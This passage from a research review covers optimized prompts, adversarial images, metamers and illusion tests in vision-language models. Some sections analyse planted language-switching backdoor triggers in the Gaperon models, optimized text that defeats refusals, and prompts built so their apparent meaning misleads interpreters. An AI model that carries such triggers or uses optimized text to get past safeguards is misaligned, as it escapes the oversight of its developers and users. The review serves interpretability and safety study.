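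In a 2023 experiment, Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a placeholder for unknown words, which generally changed the model's responses more for optimized prompts than for readable ones. This is compatible with the result from Rakotonirina and colleagues, despite the apparent contradiction, because a token may have many substitutes that have little effect on the response even if one particular placeholder has a large effect. Melamed and colleagues also counted any shift in the probabilities of the responses, while Rakotonirina and colleagues looked at the text the model produced.

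The similarity between optimized and ordinary prompts is strong evidence against treating the gibberish as a secret code. It is weaker evidence that the model processes both through the same internal steps, because the experiment measured only outputs. Two different internal processes could both depend heavily on the last token, since the model predicts the next token from that position. The Wikipedia passages were also about four times as long as the optimized prompts, so they had more room for redundant words.

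### Why the nearest words may not explain a prompt

Since the meaningful tokens in an optimized prompt often matter most, a person might be able to explain the prompt by reading it. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried this by looking at both the prompt and its continuation and marking the tokens that looked important. Those tokens had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest, so the judgements were informative.

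This approach can fail completely for continuous prompts. Because these contain no words, researchers have tried to interpret them by finding the token whose vector is nearest to each vector in the prompt. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the nearest words can be almost anything. They searched for a prompt p that minimized

task loss(p) + γ · distance(p, chosen text)

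The first term is small when the model does its task well, and the second is small when the prompt's vectors are close to those of a text the researchers chose in advance. γ sets the balance between the two terms, and the researchers usually set it to 0.01.

They ran this search on GPT-2 Large for five classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The 62 chosen texts were instructions for other tasks and random sentences from a large collection. For film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%, and the nearest words matched the chosen text with an average score of 98 out of 100. On three of the other four tasks, accuracy fell by about 2% or less in relative terms. On the fourth, it fell by 2.3% and the words matched less well. A prompt that makes the model classify reviews could therefore appear to contain instructions for something else.

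This works because the model responds to the exact vector, while the interpretation keeps only the nearest token. A vector can move far enough to change the model's behavior while its nearest token stays the same. The search needed enough vectors to adjust, and had trouble matching a text of only four tokens. The effect was stronger in larger models.

Like the altered networks with misleading feature visualizations, these prompts came from a search designed to mislead. They show that the nearest words are not a reliable explanation of a prompt, but not how often those words are wrong for prompts optimized only to do a task. The result also doesn't apply directly to optimized text, because there the model receives exactly the tokens a person sees, though the person can still misread them.

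### Newer measurements inside models

Melamed and colleagues (2025) tested whether models process optimized text through a separate pathway, using 17 open models, including versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. They again found that a classifier could easily distinguish optimized prompts from the readable prompts they imitated, using only a few activations at the last token. If this holds for larger models, companies could use such a classifier to flag text optimized to defeat refusals.

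They then tested whether these activations matter more for optimized prompts. One layer at a time, they zeroed the activations that differed most between optimized and ordinary prompts, then counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. They expected this to affect optimized prompts more, but in most layers it affected both kinds about equally, and more than zeroing random activations did. The first and last layers were exceptions in some models. The activations that best identify gibberish therefore also matter for ordinary text, which is hard to explain if they belong to a pathway used only for gibberish.

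The researchers also converted each layer's activations at the last token into a provisional prediction of the next token. In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions for the two kinds of prompt were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. The predictions had to agree at the end because the search had selected prompts that gave nearly the same output. The early similarity may mean little, since early layers may not yet have formed a useful prediction. The difference in the middle layers is more informative and suggests that the model can reach nearly the same output through different intermediate states.

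Duan and colleagues applied a similar conversion to optimized text that contained the keywords of a readable passage in the wrong order. In their examples, the tokens decoded from the middle layers appeared partly in the order of the original passage. This suggests that the model partly reconstructs ordinary language from such text, but they do not report how often this happens.

These studies make it less likely that optimized text takes a completely separate pathway, but they don't show that the processing is the same throughout. The 17 models also had at most 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

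### A planted trigger in the Gaperon models

Researchers have also traced how the Gaperon language models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, process planted triggers. The developers planted these triggers during the models' initial training. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German. These phrases are only an analogy for optimized text, because the models were trained to respond to them, whereas a search has to exploit what a model has already learned.

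The same five researchers published two analyses of these triggers in 2026. Both used activation patching, an intervention that copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another. In Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, the components were attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. The researchers ran the model on an English passage followed by a fake Latin trigger, and copied in one head's average activation from runs with the real trigger. They scored the head by

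Δ = log P(y | fake trigger, patched head) − log P(y | fake trigger)

where y is the first token of the continuation in the new language. A high score means that the head carries information that distinguishes the real trigger from a fake one. To find the heads that handle language in ordinary text, they repeated the test without triggers, by copying activations from runs on a French passage into a run on an English one. They did the same for other languages.

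They then compared the ten highest-scoring heads from each test. Across the three models and two languages, the two sets shared three to six heads, for a Jaccard index (shared heads divided by distinct heads in both sets combined) of 0.18 to 0.43. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they shared five heads for French and six for German, while two random sets of ten from its 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. The heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, were also largely the same, so these heads seem to handle language in general.

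The researchers conclude that the trigger hijacks components the model already uses. The evidence that the trigger depends on these components is mixed. Switching off the shared heads made German continuations harder for the model to predict, with or without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that extensive training on French gave those models several ways to produce it.

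Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model layer by layer. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combined information from the trigger's nine tokens at the position of the last one. The order of the three words mattered little unless the researchers reversed it completely, but shuffling tokens across words usually destroyed the effect. After these layers, the effect depended almost entirely on that last position. Replacing the activations there with those from a run without the trigger removed about 95% of the effect at each of the three layers they tested with their more careful method.

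Kulumba and colleagues also trained a classifier for each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The classifiers correctly identified ordinary French at every layer. But after the trigger, they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and late layers, and near one only in the last layer. That layer's MLP accounted for about 62% of the trigger's effect on the output. They conclude that the signal is orthogonal to the model's usual representation of language until the last layer converts it into French.

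There is good evidence that the signal is present in the middle layers, but its form is less certain. The researchers acknowledge that in many of these layers, the direction from English to French varied too much between sentence pairs to give a stable direction that the signal could be at right angles to. The triggered prompts were also English sentences with a Latin phrase at the end, so the classifiers may have been responding to the English. It would be useful to test the classifiers on English text that normally leads to French, such as "The French translation is". If they failed to detect the upcoming French there too, the detour would not be specific to the trigger.

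### Whether both Gaperon results can hold

The two results are compatible if they describe different stages of processing. The classifiers missed the French signal most clearly in layers 17 to 26, while the shared heads that stood out for French were in layers 27 and 30. The model could therefore represent the trigger's signal in an unusual form in its middle layers, then process it with later heads that it also uses for ordinary French. Kulumba and colleagues offer a similar explanation, in which the last layer processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French the same way.

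The order of the layers doesn't resolve every conflict. The shared components were attention heads, whereas the main component in the last layer was an MLP. Kulumba and colleagues also found no component between layers 8 and 30 that clearly strengthened the signal, apart from an unstable contribution from attention in layer 17, so the heads in layers 27 and 30 seem to contribute little. One possible reason for the conflict is that Lasnier and colleagues ranked heads only against other heads. A head could be among the top ten and still contribute far less than the final MLP, and the Jaccard index doesn't account for the size of the contributions.

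The studies also used different baselines. One replaced the trigger with similar Latin phrases, and the other replaced it mostly with random noise, which sometimes made the model produce broken text. Researchers could test whether the shared heads pass the signal to the last layer by switching off those heads in triggered runs and measuring how much the final MLP still contributes to French.

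## Do shared errors mean shared mechanisms? People and networks compared

Whether two systems make the same unusual mistake is not a reliable sign of whether they work alike. Researchers have used such comparisons to conclude both that people and neural networks work alike and that they work differently. Two systems may make the same mistake because they learned from similar images, or because the experiment offered few other answers. Systems that work in nearly the same way can also make different mistakes. Nakkiran's bug-only attacks fooled one network almost every time but fooled a second network of the same design less than 1% of the time.

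### Adversarial photographs shown for a fraction of a second

Researchers can't compute gradients for a person, but they can attack networks and test whether the attacks transfer to people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried this with 38 participants. They altered photographs of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbages so that ten networks would mistake each one for the other member of its pair. To make transfer more likely, they added a first stage to each network that blurred the image towards its edges, much as the eye does. Pixel values changed by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people could notice but which didn't mislead them if they had time to look.

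Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns. The participant classified the photograph by pressing one of two buttons, so guessing would be right half the time. At this speed people make mistakes even with unaltered photographs, so a small effect of the attack can show up in their accuracy.

Any added noise might make a picture harder to recognize, so as a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it. This kept the pattern's overall statistics, but it no longer lined up with the photograph. The flipped changes hardly affected two networks that had not been used to find the pattern. Some people took part with more than one pair of categories, which gave 91 comparisons. In 61 of these, accuracy was lower with the adversarial photographs than with the flipped controls. In *Subtle adversarial image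 manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment with the same numbers of participants, and probably the same data. They estimate that the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points.

Veerabadran and colleagues accept that the changes may have hidden details that people needed, which could be a simpler explanation for some of this increase. In a version of the cat and dog task without a time limit, the error rate was still 13.5% for the adversarial photographs and 8.9% for the controls.

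Another of the 2018 tests is less open to this objection, because neither answer on offer was correct. In one case, the researchers altered a photograph of an airplane so that networks would call it a dog, then asked people to choose between "cat" and "dog". With all three pairs of categories, people picked the attack's target significantly more than half the time. They should have picked each answer equally often if the changes had merely spoiled the picture.

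### Guessing a network's answers

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed online participants pictures that a network had misclassified, told them that a machine had given surprising answers, and asked them to guess those answers. Many of the pictures were patterns that a search had built from scratch, such as a round golden blob that the classifier AlexNet classified as a bagel. Seven of the eight experiments had 200 participants and one had 400.

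Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated how often people agreed with it on average:

| Pictures | Choice | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns built from scratch | Network's label or a random label | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
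| Patterns built from scratch | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns built from scratch | 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns built from scratch | 48 labels, giving one's own answer | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | Eight pictures for one label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | Nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
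| Photographs with a small altered patch | Network's label or a random label | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Computer-generated objects with altered surfaces | Network's label or a random label | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures suggest very different levels of agreement. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, someone guessing blindly will match the network once on average, so people with two or more matches counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that by this method 45% of blindfolded participants would seem to agree with the network. None of the 335 people in these two experiments matched the network on 24 or more pictures.

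Average agreement was still almost five times the chance rate, and a small number of pictures accounted for much of it. One that AlexNet classified as a chain-link fence actually looked like one. On 21 of the 48 pictures, agreement was at or below chance.

### How the options and pictures change the result

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using colour and shape to rule out unsuitable labels. They tested this with ten of the pictures, all of which the network had classified with more than 99% confidence. When 100 people chose between the network's label and three random ones, they picked the network's label 49.8% of the time. Another 100 people chose between the network's label and three others that fitted the same visible details. For example, one picture contained a bright orange curve that the network classified as a volcano, and the alternatives were a lighter, a missile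 and a table lamp. This group picked the network's label 28.5% of the time, when guessing would give 25%.

The details that suggested "volcano" to people were not enough to make them prefer it to "table lamp", whereas the network preferred it to all 999 other labels. Zhou and Firestone had tried to make their own test harder by offering the network's second choice as the alternative, and people still did better than chance. But when a network is almost certain of one label, its second choice may not be the alternative that people find most tempting.

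The choice of pictures had a similar effect. For the same ten labels, Dujmović and colleagues ran a preliminary study to identify the pictures that people found most and least convincing. When people then chose from four labels, their agreement with the network was well above chance (25%) for the most convincing pictures and significantly below it for the least convincing. Selecting pictures this way guarantees some difference, but both sets had fooled the network. In another experiment, the researchers built static-like patterns to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18, and asked people which of three patterns best matched a label. Agreement was at chance overall, and was not significantly above chance for any single pattern.

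Dujmović and colleagues tested whether people agree more with networks on pictures that fool many networks, since these are less likely to depend on one network's quirks. They selected 20 pictures that at least nine of ten networks had labelled the same way. People again agreed with the networks more often than chance when the alternative labels were random. When the alternatives fitted the visible details, people agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance, even though two randomly chosen networks agreed with each other more than 90% of the time.

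Zhou and Firestone did not claim that people recognize these patterns as familiar objects. They point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is a dog. A classifier's output can't reflect this difference because the classifier must choose a label, and the participants had to choose one too. The results show that people can see some of the resemblances that influence a network, but not that people use those resemblances to recognize a real bagel.

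Disagreement doesn't prove that people and networks recognize objects differently, either. Zhou and Firestone note that changes like those in the panda photograph may not affect people because human eyes cannot detect them, whatever happens at later stages of vision. Dujmović and colleagues reply that limited eyesight can't be the main explanation, because networks also fail after changes that anyone can see, such as a new colour or an unusual pose.

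### Tiny changes and unlimited time

Later experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller changes and let people look for as long as they liked. In one, 389 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph. For example, the search might have pushed one version of an omelette towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants then chose the version that looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Someone guessing would agree with the attack half the time.

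When no pixel value changed by more than 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, people chose the version that the attack predicted in 52% of trials. A network not used in the search did so in 85.3%. Averaged over four sizes of change, up to 16, the human bias was about 5 to 7 percentage points. Participants typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily, according to *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024).

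The effect is small, but people could not have produced it by always choosing the more distorted version, because their choice within the same pair depended on the question. Two similar experiments, with 389 and 396 people, also found a bias in the predicted direction. These results don't contradict Wichmann and Geirhos's conjecture that such small changes could never make a person see a crocodile in a photograph of bananas, since people in these experiments still saw an omelette.

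These results also show how easily researchers can overlook a shared sensitivity. If the experimenters had asked only what was in the photograph, people would have answered "omelette" and seemed immune to the attack. Asking about cats revealed an influence that the picture's obvious content normally overwhelms.

A shared bias doesn't necessarily mean that people and networks process images in the same way. Veerabadran and colleagues built attacks using a convolutional network, which detects local patterns and has a structure partly inspired by the visual system, and a self-attention network, which can combine information from anywhere in the image. Both attacks biased people in the predicted direction. In a direct comparison, people usually judged the self-attention network's images to be more like the target, although its design resembles the visual system less.

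The researchers conclude that people and networks are similar mainly because both are sensitive to the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images. This fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that many attacks use patterns that do predict the label. It also helps explain why people and networks could share a bias that differs so much in strength. But they agreed only weakly on individual images. The human bias had correlations of between 0.13 and 0.29 with the bias of a network not used in the search. The attacks may also have drawn faint outlines that people could see. In the direct comparison, people tended to prefer the image whose changes contained stronger edges.

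### Metamers of a single network

Adversarial examples test whether two systems respond to the same small changes. Metamers test whether they ignore the same large ones. When Feather and colleagues adjusted a noise image x′ to match a natural image x at one stage of a network, they minimized

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

where f(x) is the list of activations that x produces at that stage, and ‖ · ‖ is the length of a list treated as a vector. They accepted the result only if the activations matched far better than those of two randomly chosen images, and if the network gave both images the same label.

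A stage usually has many metamers. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies a general rule to networks that process graphs. Suppose an input has d values, but small changes to it can alter the activations in only r independent ways. Then d − r independent small changes to the input leave the activations almost unchanged. In the colour-matching example, d was 31 and r was 3, which left 28. Inputs that match at one stage also match at later ones, so the set of metamers can grow with depth but can't shrink.

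If a network discards only information that people don't need for recognition, people should still be able to recognize its metamers. Feather and colleagues tested this with ten image networks, in experiments with about 20 people each. Participants assigned each image to one of 16 categories, so chance accuracy was 6.25%. They recognized metamers from early stages well, partly because these closely resembled the original images. Recognition fell from stage to stage and was near chance by the last ones, where many of the images looked like noise.

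Two speech-recognition networks gave the same pattern when 20 listeners tried to identify words from a list of 793. Networks that learned from images without labels also had unrecognizable late-stage metamers, so training with labels can't be the only cause. Training networks to rely less on texture did not make their metamers more recognizable.

Feather and colleagues did not require metamers to look identical to the originals, because people use vision for many purposes and may notice differences that don't matter for recognizing an object. Their test can rule out a network as a complete account of human recognition, but it cannot confirm one. A network that simply passed every pixel through unchanged would score perfectly, because its only metamer for each image would be the image itself.

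### Equal robustness, different metamers

Adversarial training made late-stage metamers easier for people to recognize, whereas training with random noise did not. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between resistance to attack and how well people recognized the metamers. These results therefore don't show that a network becomes more like human vision as it becomes harder to fool.

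Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted attacks about equally well, and better than the original, but they discarded different information. The first smoothed signals before reducing their resolution, to avoid the distortions that this step otherwise causes. The second began with a stage modelled on the primary visual cortex. People recognized the first version's metamers much more often than the second's, especially those from intermediate stages, so the version modelled partly on the brain was less like people in this respect.

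Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on other networks. The others generally failed to recognize late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50, and metamers that were hard for other networks to recognize were usually hard for people too. Much of the mismatch with people therefore comes from quirks of individual networks. People's failure to recognize these metamers doesn't prove that human vision works in a fundamentally different way, because many networks with similar designs and training also fail to recognize each other's metamers.

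People may also have individual quirks. Feather and colleagues could not build metamers for a particular person, because that requires access to the person's internal responses. But they doubt that such quirks are inevitable, because some changes to a network's training or design considerably reduced its quirks.

### Matching several networks at once

If the metamers are unrecognizable because of one network's quirks, an image that matches several networks should be easier to recognize. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) by adjusting an image for a few steps to match one network, then switching to the next and repeating the cycle thousands of times. They used groups of three or four networks and built metamers for stages at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth.

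For groups of convolutional networks, this produced recognizable images even at the latest of these stages. Other networks recognized about 42% of the late-stage metamers on average, whereas the figure was usually below 20% in earlier experiments. When the convolutional networks had also been adversarially trained, the metamers closely resembled the original photographs, apart from a checkerboard pattern in light areas.

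The result supports the idea that many of the differences a single convolutional network ignores are specific to that network. An image can exploit one network's blind spot only if the other networks in the group share it. Elsayed and colleagues had used similar reasoning when they attacked ten networks at once. In an informal comparison, an altered cat image looked less like a dog to them when they attacked fewer networks.

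However, Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with other networks and standard measures of image quality, not with people. Human and network recognition agreed closely in the earlier study, but they may not agree on images made in a different way. Matching more networks also constrains the image more tightly. Each additional network can raise r in the rule above, so the image may end up closer to the original even if the networks are not particularly similar to human vision. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare a group of networks with a single network that constrains the image equally tightly.

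The method also worked poorly for transformers, the family of networks that use self-attention. Their combined late-stage metamers looked unnatural, and other networks rarely recognized them. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking metamers, but other networks still had trouble recognizing them. Networks in a group can therefore share blind spots, and a natural-looking image may still lack what another system needs to recognize it.

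### Networks that reproduce classical illusions

Researchers can also start with a known human error, such as a classical illusion, and test whether a network makes it. Several networks do, including the lightness network that showed the Hermann illusion. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) cites earlier work in which networks trained for prediction reproduced the motion that people see in certain still pictures.

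If a network shows an illusion but was never trained on it or on descriptions of it, the illusion must come from how the network processes images. But this doesn't show that the network and the brain use the same steps. Gregory expected any efficient seeing machine to have similar illusions, so the two may share an illusion only because they face the same problem.

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, are harder to interpret because their training data include famous illusions along with explanations of what people see. If a model answers that one line in the Müller-Lyer figure looks longer, the fins may have distorted its internal estimate of length, or it may have recognized the figure and repeated what it learned in training.

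In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) separated these possibilities by altering ten well-known figures so that the illusion disappeared. In the altered Müller-Lyer figure, one line really was much longer. An ordinary duck replaced the drawing that can look like either a duck or a rabbit. A person sees what is there, but a model that relies on the figure's general appearance may treat the altered version as the famous illusion.

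Ullman tested eight models. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro Vision gave human-like answers to most of the real illusions, but also described most of the altered pictures as illusions. They sometimes did the same with the control pictures, simpler drawings meant only to check that the models could answer the question. When Ullman began each question with "In the following visual illusion", the three models treated all or nearly all of the altered pictures as illusions. The other five models did poorly on every kind of picture, so their answers reveal little about illusions.

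If a model labels two plainly unequal lines in an altered picture as equal, its human-like answer to the original illusion probably did not come from a human-like distortion of length. But Ullman's scoring gave a model full credit either for reporting what people see or for identifying the figure as an illusion, so it could not show whether the model misjudged the figure or recognized the illusion. The study also used a small set of pictures and no human participants.

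### Actual and apparent size

Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, asked about reality and appearance separately. For the Ebbinghaus figure, for example, one question was which circle is bigger and another was which circle appears bigger. The options for both were left, right or the same. The researchers used 28 pictures of real illusions and 28 altered versions, in which the circle that looked bigger really was bigger. After having 52 people check a selection of the pictures, they dropped the Ponzo figure because only 28.9% of participants saw the intended effect.

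The scores below are for models given no example answers. Each model's score for the altered pictures includes a picture only if that model had answered both questions correctly for the original version.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real illusions: both answers correct | 75.0% | 60.7% | 62.5% |
| Altered pictures: both answers correct | 14.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Altered pictures: only the answer about appearance correct | 81.0% | 94.1% | 0% |

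On the real illusions alone, one model seemed to understand the figures better than people did. On the altered pictures, both models usually answered that one circle appeared bigger but that the two were the same size. That answer was wrong for these pictures, though it would be right for the famous figure.

GPT-4o plausibly made its errors because it recalled the illusion. When the researchers removed the surrounding circles and other misleading elements from the altered pictures, it answered both questions correctly 52.4% of the time, up from 14.3%. Claude 3.5 improved only to 11.8%. It still tended to call unequal things equal in pictures with little left to suggest an illusion, so it may instead have been bad at comparing abstract shapes. Without these control pictures, the two models would have seemed to make the same error for the same reason.

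### Seeing an illusion or recalling its description

Watanabe's study used newer models and varied both the pictures and the instructions. It covered 25 illusions in 300 newly drawn images. Each illusion had a normal version, a version with the misleading elements reversed, and a control without them. Reversing the Müller-Lyer figure, for instance, swaps the fins so that the other line should look longer.

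Watanabe asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 about each image under eight kinds of instruction. Some were neutral, some warned the model not to be fooled, and others named the illusion or stated the true answer. One kind gave the model a false fact, and another asked about the physical truth instead of the appearance. Watanabe had both models answer with and without thinking step by step first, and collected 460,800 answers.

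A model might favour a particular answer, such as "top", for reasons unrelated to the illusion. For questions with two sides, Watanabe therefore counted only the answers that named a side, and calculated

D = illusion-side answers / (illusion-side answers + other-side answers)

over the normal and reversed images together. A model that always says "top" will be on the illusion side in half the images, which gives D = 0.5. A value close to 1 means that the answers change when the fins do.

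After being told the true answer, Sonnet with thinking had an average D of 0.85, and Haiku without thinking had 0.55. For yes-or-no questions, Watanabe instead subtracted the share of illusion answers on the control images from the share on the illusion images. Across both measures, 16 of the 25 illusions had a picture-dependent effect on Sonnet with thinking, compared with 6 for Haiku without thinking.

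Other answers clearly came from recognizing the figure. The Kanizsa figure makes people see a triangle that isn't there, because notches in three discs seem to mark its corners. When Watanabe turned the notches outwards, the triangle should have disappeared, but the models still reported it in 90% to 100% of cases. They also reported movement or shimmering in at least 94% of the control images for two motion illusions.

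The same model could rely on the picture for one question and on the figure's reputation for another. In the "rotating snakes" illusion, still rings seem to turn. The models said the control image was rotating in at least 92% of cases, although people see no movement in it. But when Sonnet with thinking had to say which way the real illusion was turning, it almost always chose the direction that the pattern of light and dark predicts for people (D = 0.99 with the neutral question). Haiku chose one direction regardless of the pattern.

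The wording of the question had a large effect. When Watanabe asked which line was actually longer, or an equivalent question, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time, and Haiku gave it 3% of the time with thinking and 13% without. When the question was about appearance, the models gave the illusory answer 71% to 89% of the time, even after they had been told the truth. People also keep seeing an illusion after they learn the truth, but Watanabe acknowledges that the models may only have learned how people describe these figures.

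A model may have learned the general rule that a line with outward fins looks longer. It can apply this rule just by detecting which line has outward fins, so its answer will switch when the figures are reversed. D therefore shows that the model uses the picture, but not that the fins affect how it estimates length.

The accurate answers about physical size are also ambiguous, because a model could have either compared the lines accurately or recognized the figure and remembered that its lines are equal. "The same" was the correct answer to most questions about physical size in the illusions. Watanabe checked that the models could detect a real difference of 10%, but only in control images without fins or other misleading elements. The altered pictures used by Ullman and by Shinozaki and colleagues can distinguish the two explanations, because the remembered answer is wrong for those pictures.

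A better test would keep the fins and vary the true difference between the lines in small steps, as Makowski and colleagues did with people. If the fins make one line seem 10% longer to a model, the other line will have to be about 10% longer before the model judges them equal, and this extra length should change with the angle of the fins. We would not expect such graded errors from a model that only recalls the name of the figure or a rule about fins. Researchers with access to a model's activations could also check whether the fins change its internal estimate of length, and then intervene to see whether that change causes the answer.

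## Can optimized inputs recover an answer that is already known?

Researchers who find a strange image or string by optimization usually have no known answer to compare it with. If a trigger has been planted in the model, they can run a search that has no access to the trigger and then compare the result with it. A feature of known meaning allows a similar test, although the "known" meaning is often only a summary of the texts that activate the feature most.

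A search can find an input that produces the planted behaviour but looks nothing like the trigger. Even finding the trigger does not explain how the model gets from it to the behaviour. So far, searches have been good at producing strong activations but poor at recovering triggers, and the best recovery results come from methods that do not optimize the input.

### Searching for readable text

The token-swapping search usually returns gibberish, which is hard to compare with a feature's supposed meaning. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, introduced Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which looks for text that activates a chosen part of a model and still reads fairly naturally. It tries to maximize

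f(t) − λ · C(t)

where f(t) is the activation that prompt t produces. C(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy, the average of −log P(token | preceding tokens) according to a language model. It is low when each token is easy to predict, as in ordinary prose. The number λ sets how much activation the search will give up for readability.

Suppose one prompt has an activation of 7 and a cross-entropy of 4, and a more garbled one has 10 and 8. With λ = 0.5 they score 5 and 6, so the garbled prompt wins. With λ = 1 they score 3 and 2, so the readable one wins. The best λ differs from feature to feature, so EPO uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10. In the main experiments it worked as follows:

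1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens each.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient to shortlist 512 replacement tokens for every position.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced from the shortlist. This gives 256 candidates.
4. Run the model on all the candidates and keep the best one for each value of λ. The same candidate may win for several values.
5. Repeat this 300 times. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one of the prompts, which helps the search escape from dead ends.

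The result is a set of prompts in which the more effective ones are less readable. In one test, Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that would make the model Pythia-12B predict the word "dog" next, excluding prompts that contained the word. They measured readability by perplexity, which is e raised to the cross-entropy and is about 40 for a typical passage of that length from the training data. The prompt "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" had a perplexity of 91 and gave "dog" a raw score 0.97 higher than that of the next most likely token. The prompt with the largest lead, 4.62, began "canine reading Bh triv" and had a perplexity of 18,840.

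In 60 runs of the method on a single neuron in the same model, almost every prompt that activated the neuron above 5 contained a phrase like "for example", "i.e." or "eg". The runs also produced the Spanish "ejemplo" and misspellings such as "Exsample". Some of the strongest prompts combined several of these phrases, which led Thompson and colleagues to suggest that the neuron responds to each phrase and activates more strongly when several are present. A search through 500 million tokens of training text had not found such combinations.

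The same experiment shows why one optimized prompt is weak evidence. The highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2 depending on the random starting prompts, so a researcher who ran the search once might have missed the pattern. Many unrelated prompts also activated the neuron, at levels up to 5, so "responds to examples" describes only its strongest activations. Thompson and colleagues warn that the prompts that activate a neuron most strongly may not represent its typical function.

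### When the label is wrong

*ContextBench* applied EPO to 205 features that sparse autoencoders had found in two language models. It also tested two extensions of EPO. The first periodically gives the current prompts to GPT-4o, which proposes more natural versions. The second keeps the tokens that activate the feature most and has another model rewrite the text around them. The benchmark counted only prompts with cross-entropy in a range typical of human writing. EPO activated about 95% of the features more strongly than the best examples from a large text collection. The second extension beat plain EPO on 60% of features.

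In one case, the published description of a feature was misleading. Prompts that GPT-4o wrote from the description activated the feature only weakly, while the searches showed that the feature responded mostly to the number "1". So when an optimized input doesn't match a feature's description, the description may be wrong. To find out which of the two is misleading, researchers have to test new inputs that fit the description but don't resemble the optimized input, or the reverse.

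Readable text can also succeed for an unintended reason. In another task, the search had to edit a story so that economists would call a politician's healthcare plan "rash" instead of "sound". It inserted "shingles" and "fever", which made the medical meaning of "rash" more likely. In eight of 20 sampled stories, EPO inserted the target word itself. These edits show which words influence the prediction, but they provide little evidence about how the model judges a plan to be hasty.

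### What ADAPT changes

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, attribute many failed searches to the starting point and the path the search happens to take. They studied Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the standard token-swapping search, which has no term for readability. When they ran it several times from the same starting prompt, the final activations typically differed by about 20% of the highest activation found in ordinary text. The replacements that the gradient ranked highest were only slightly more likely than others to help, though they included a disproportionate share of the big improvements.

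ADAPT first builds prompts from single tokens by adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability, keeping the versions that activate the feature most. It then improves these prompts by mixing gradient-guided replacements with replacements drawn from the model's own predictions. It divides the prompts into three groups and keeps the best from each, even if another group's prompts score higher, so that the search does not narrow too early to variations of a single prompt. A penalty for unreadable text becomes strong only late in the search.

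Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT, GCG and EPO on 486 features from Gemma 2 2B, judging prompts only by how strongly they activated each feature. ADAPT found a stronger prompt than GCG for 70.4% of the features and a stronger one than EPO for 78.6%. GCG beat EPO on 63.2%, whereas in *ContextBench* EPO beat GCG on 92.4%. The two results are compatible because *ContextBench* excluded text outside its readable range, which removed most of GCG's prompts.

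Cardoso and colleagues then tested whether a readability penalty helps, perhaps by steering the search away from dead ends full of gibberish. They ran GCG with penalties of four strengths on 50 features, most of them difficult. Stronger penalties led to lower activations across the whole set, so the penalty hindered the search.

The other possible benefit is that the results are easier to understand. Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the known examples). Adding a penalty to GCG did not significantly change the scores. Prompts from ADAPT scored significantly higher, and among GCG's prompts, those with higher activations tended to be easier to interpret.

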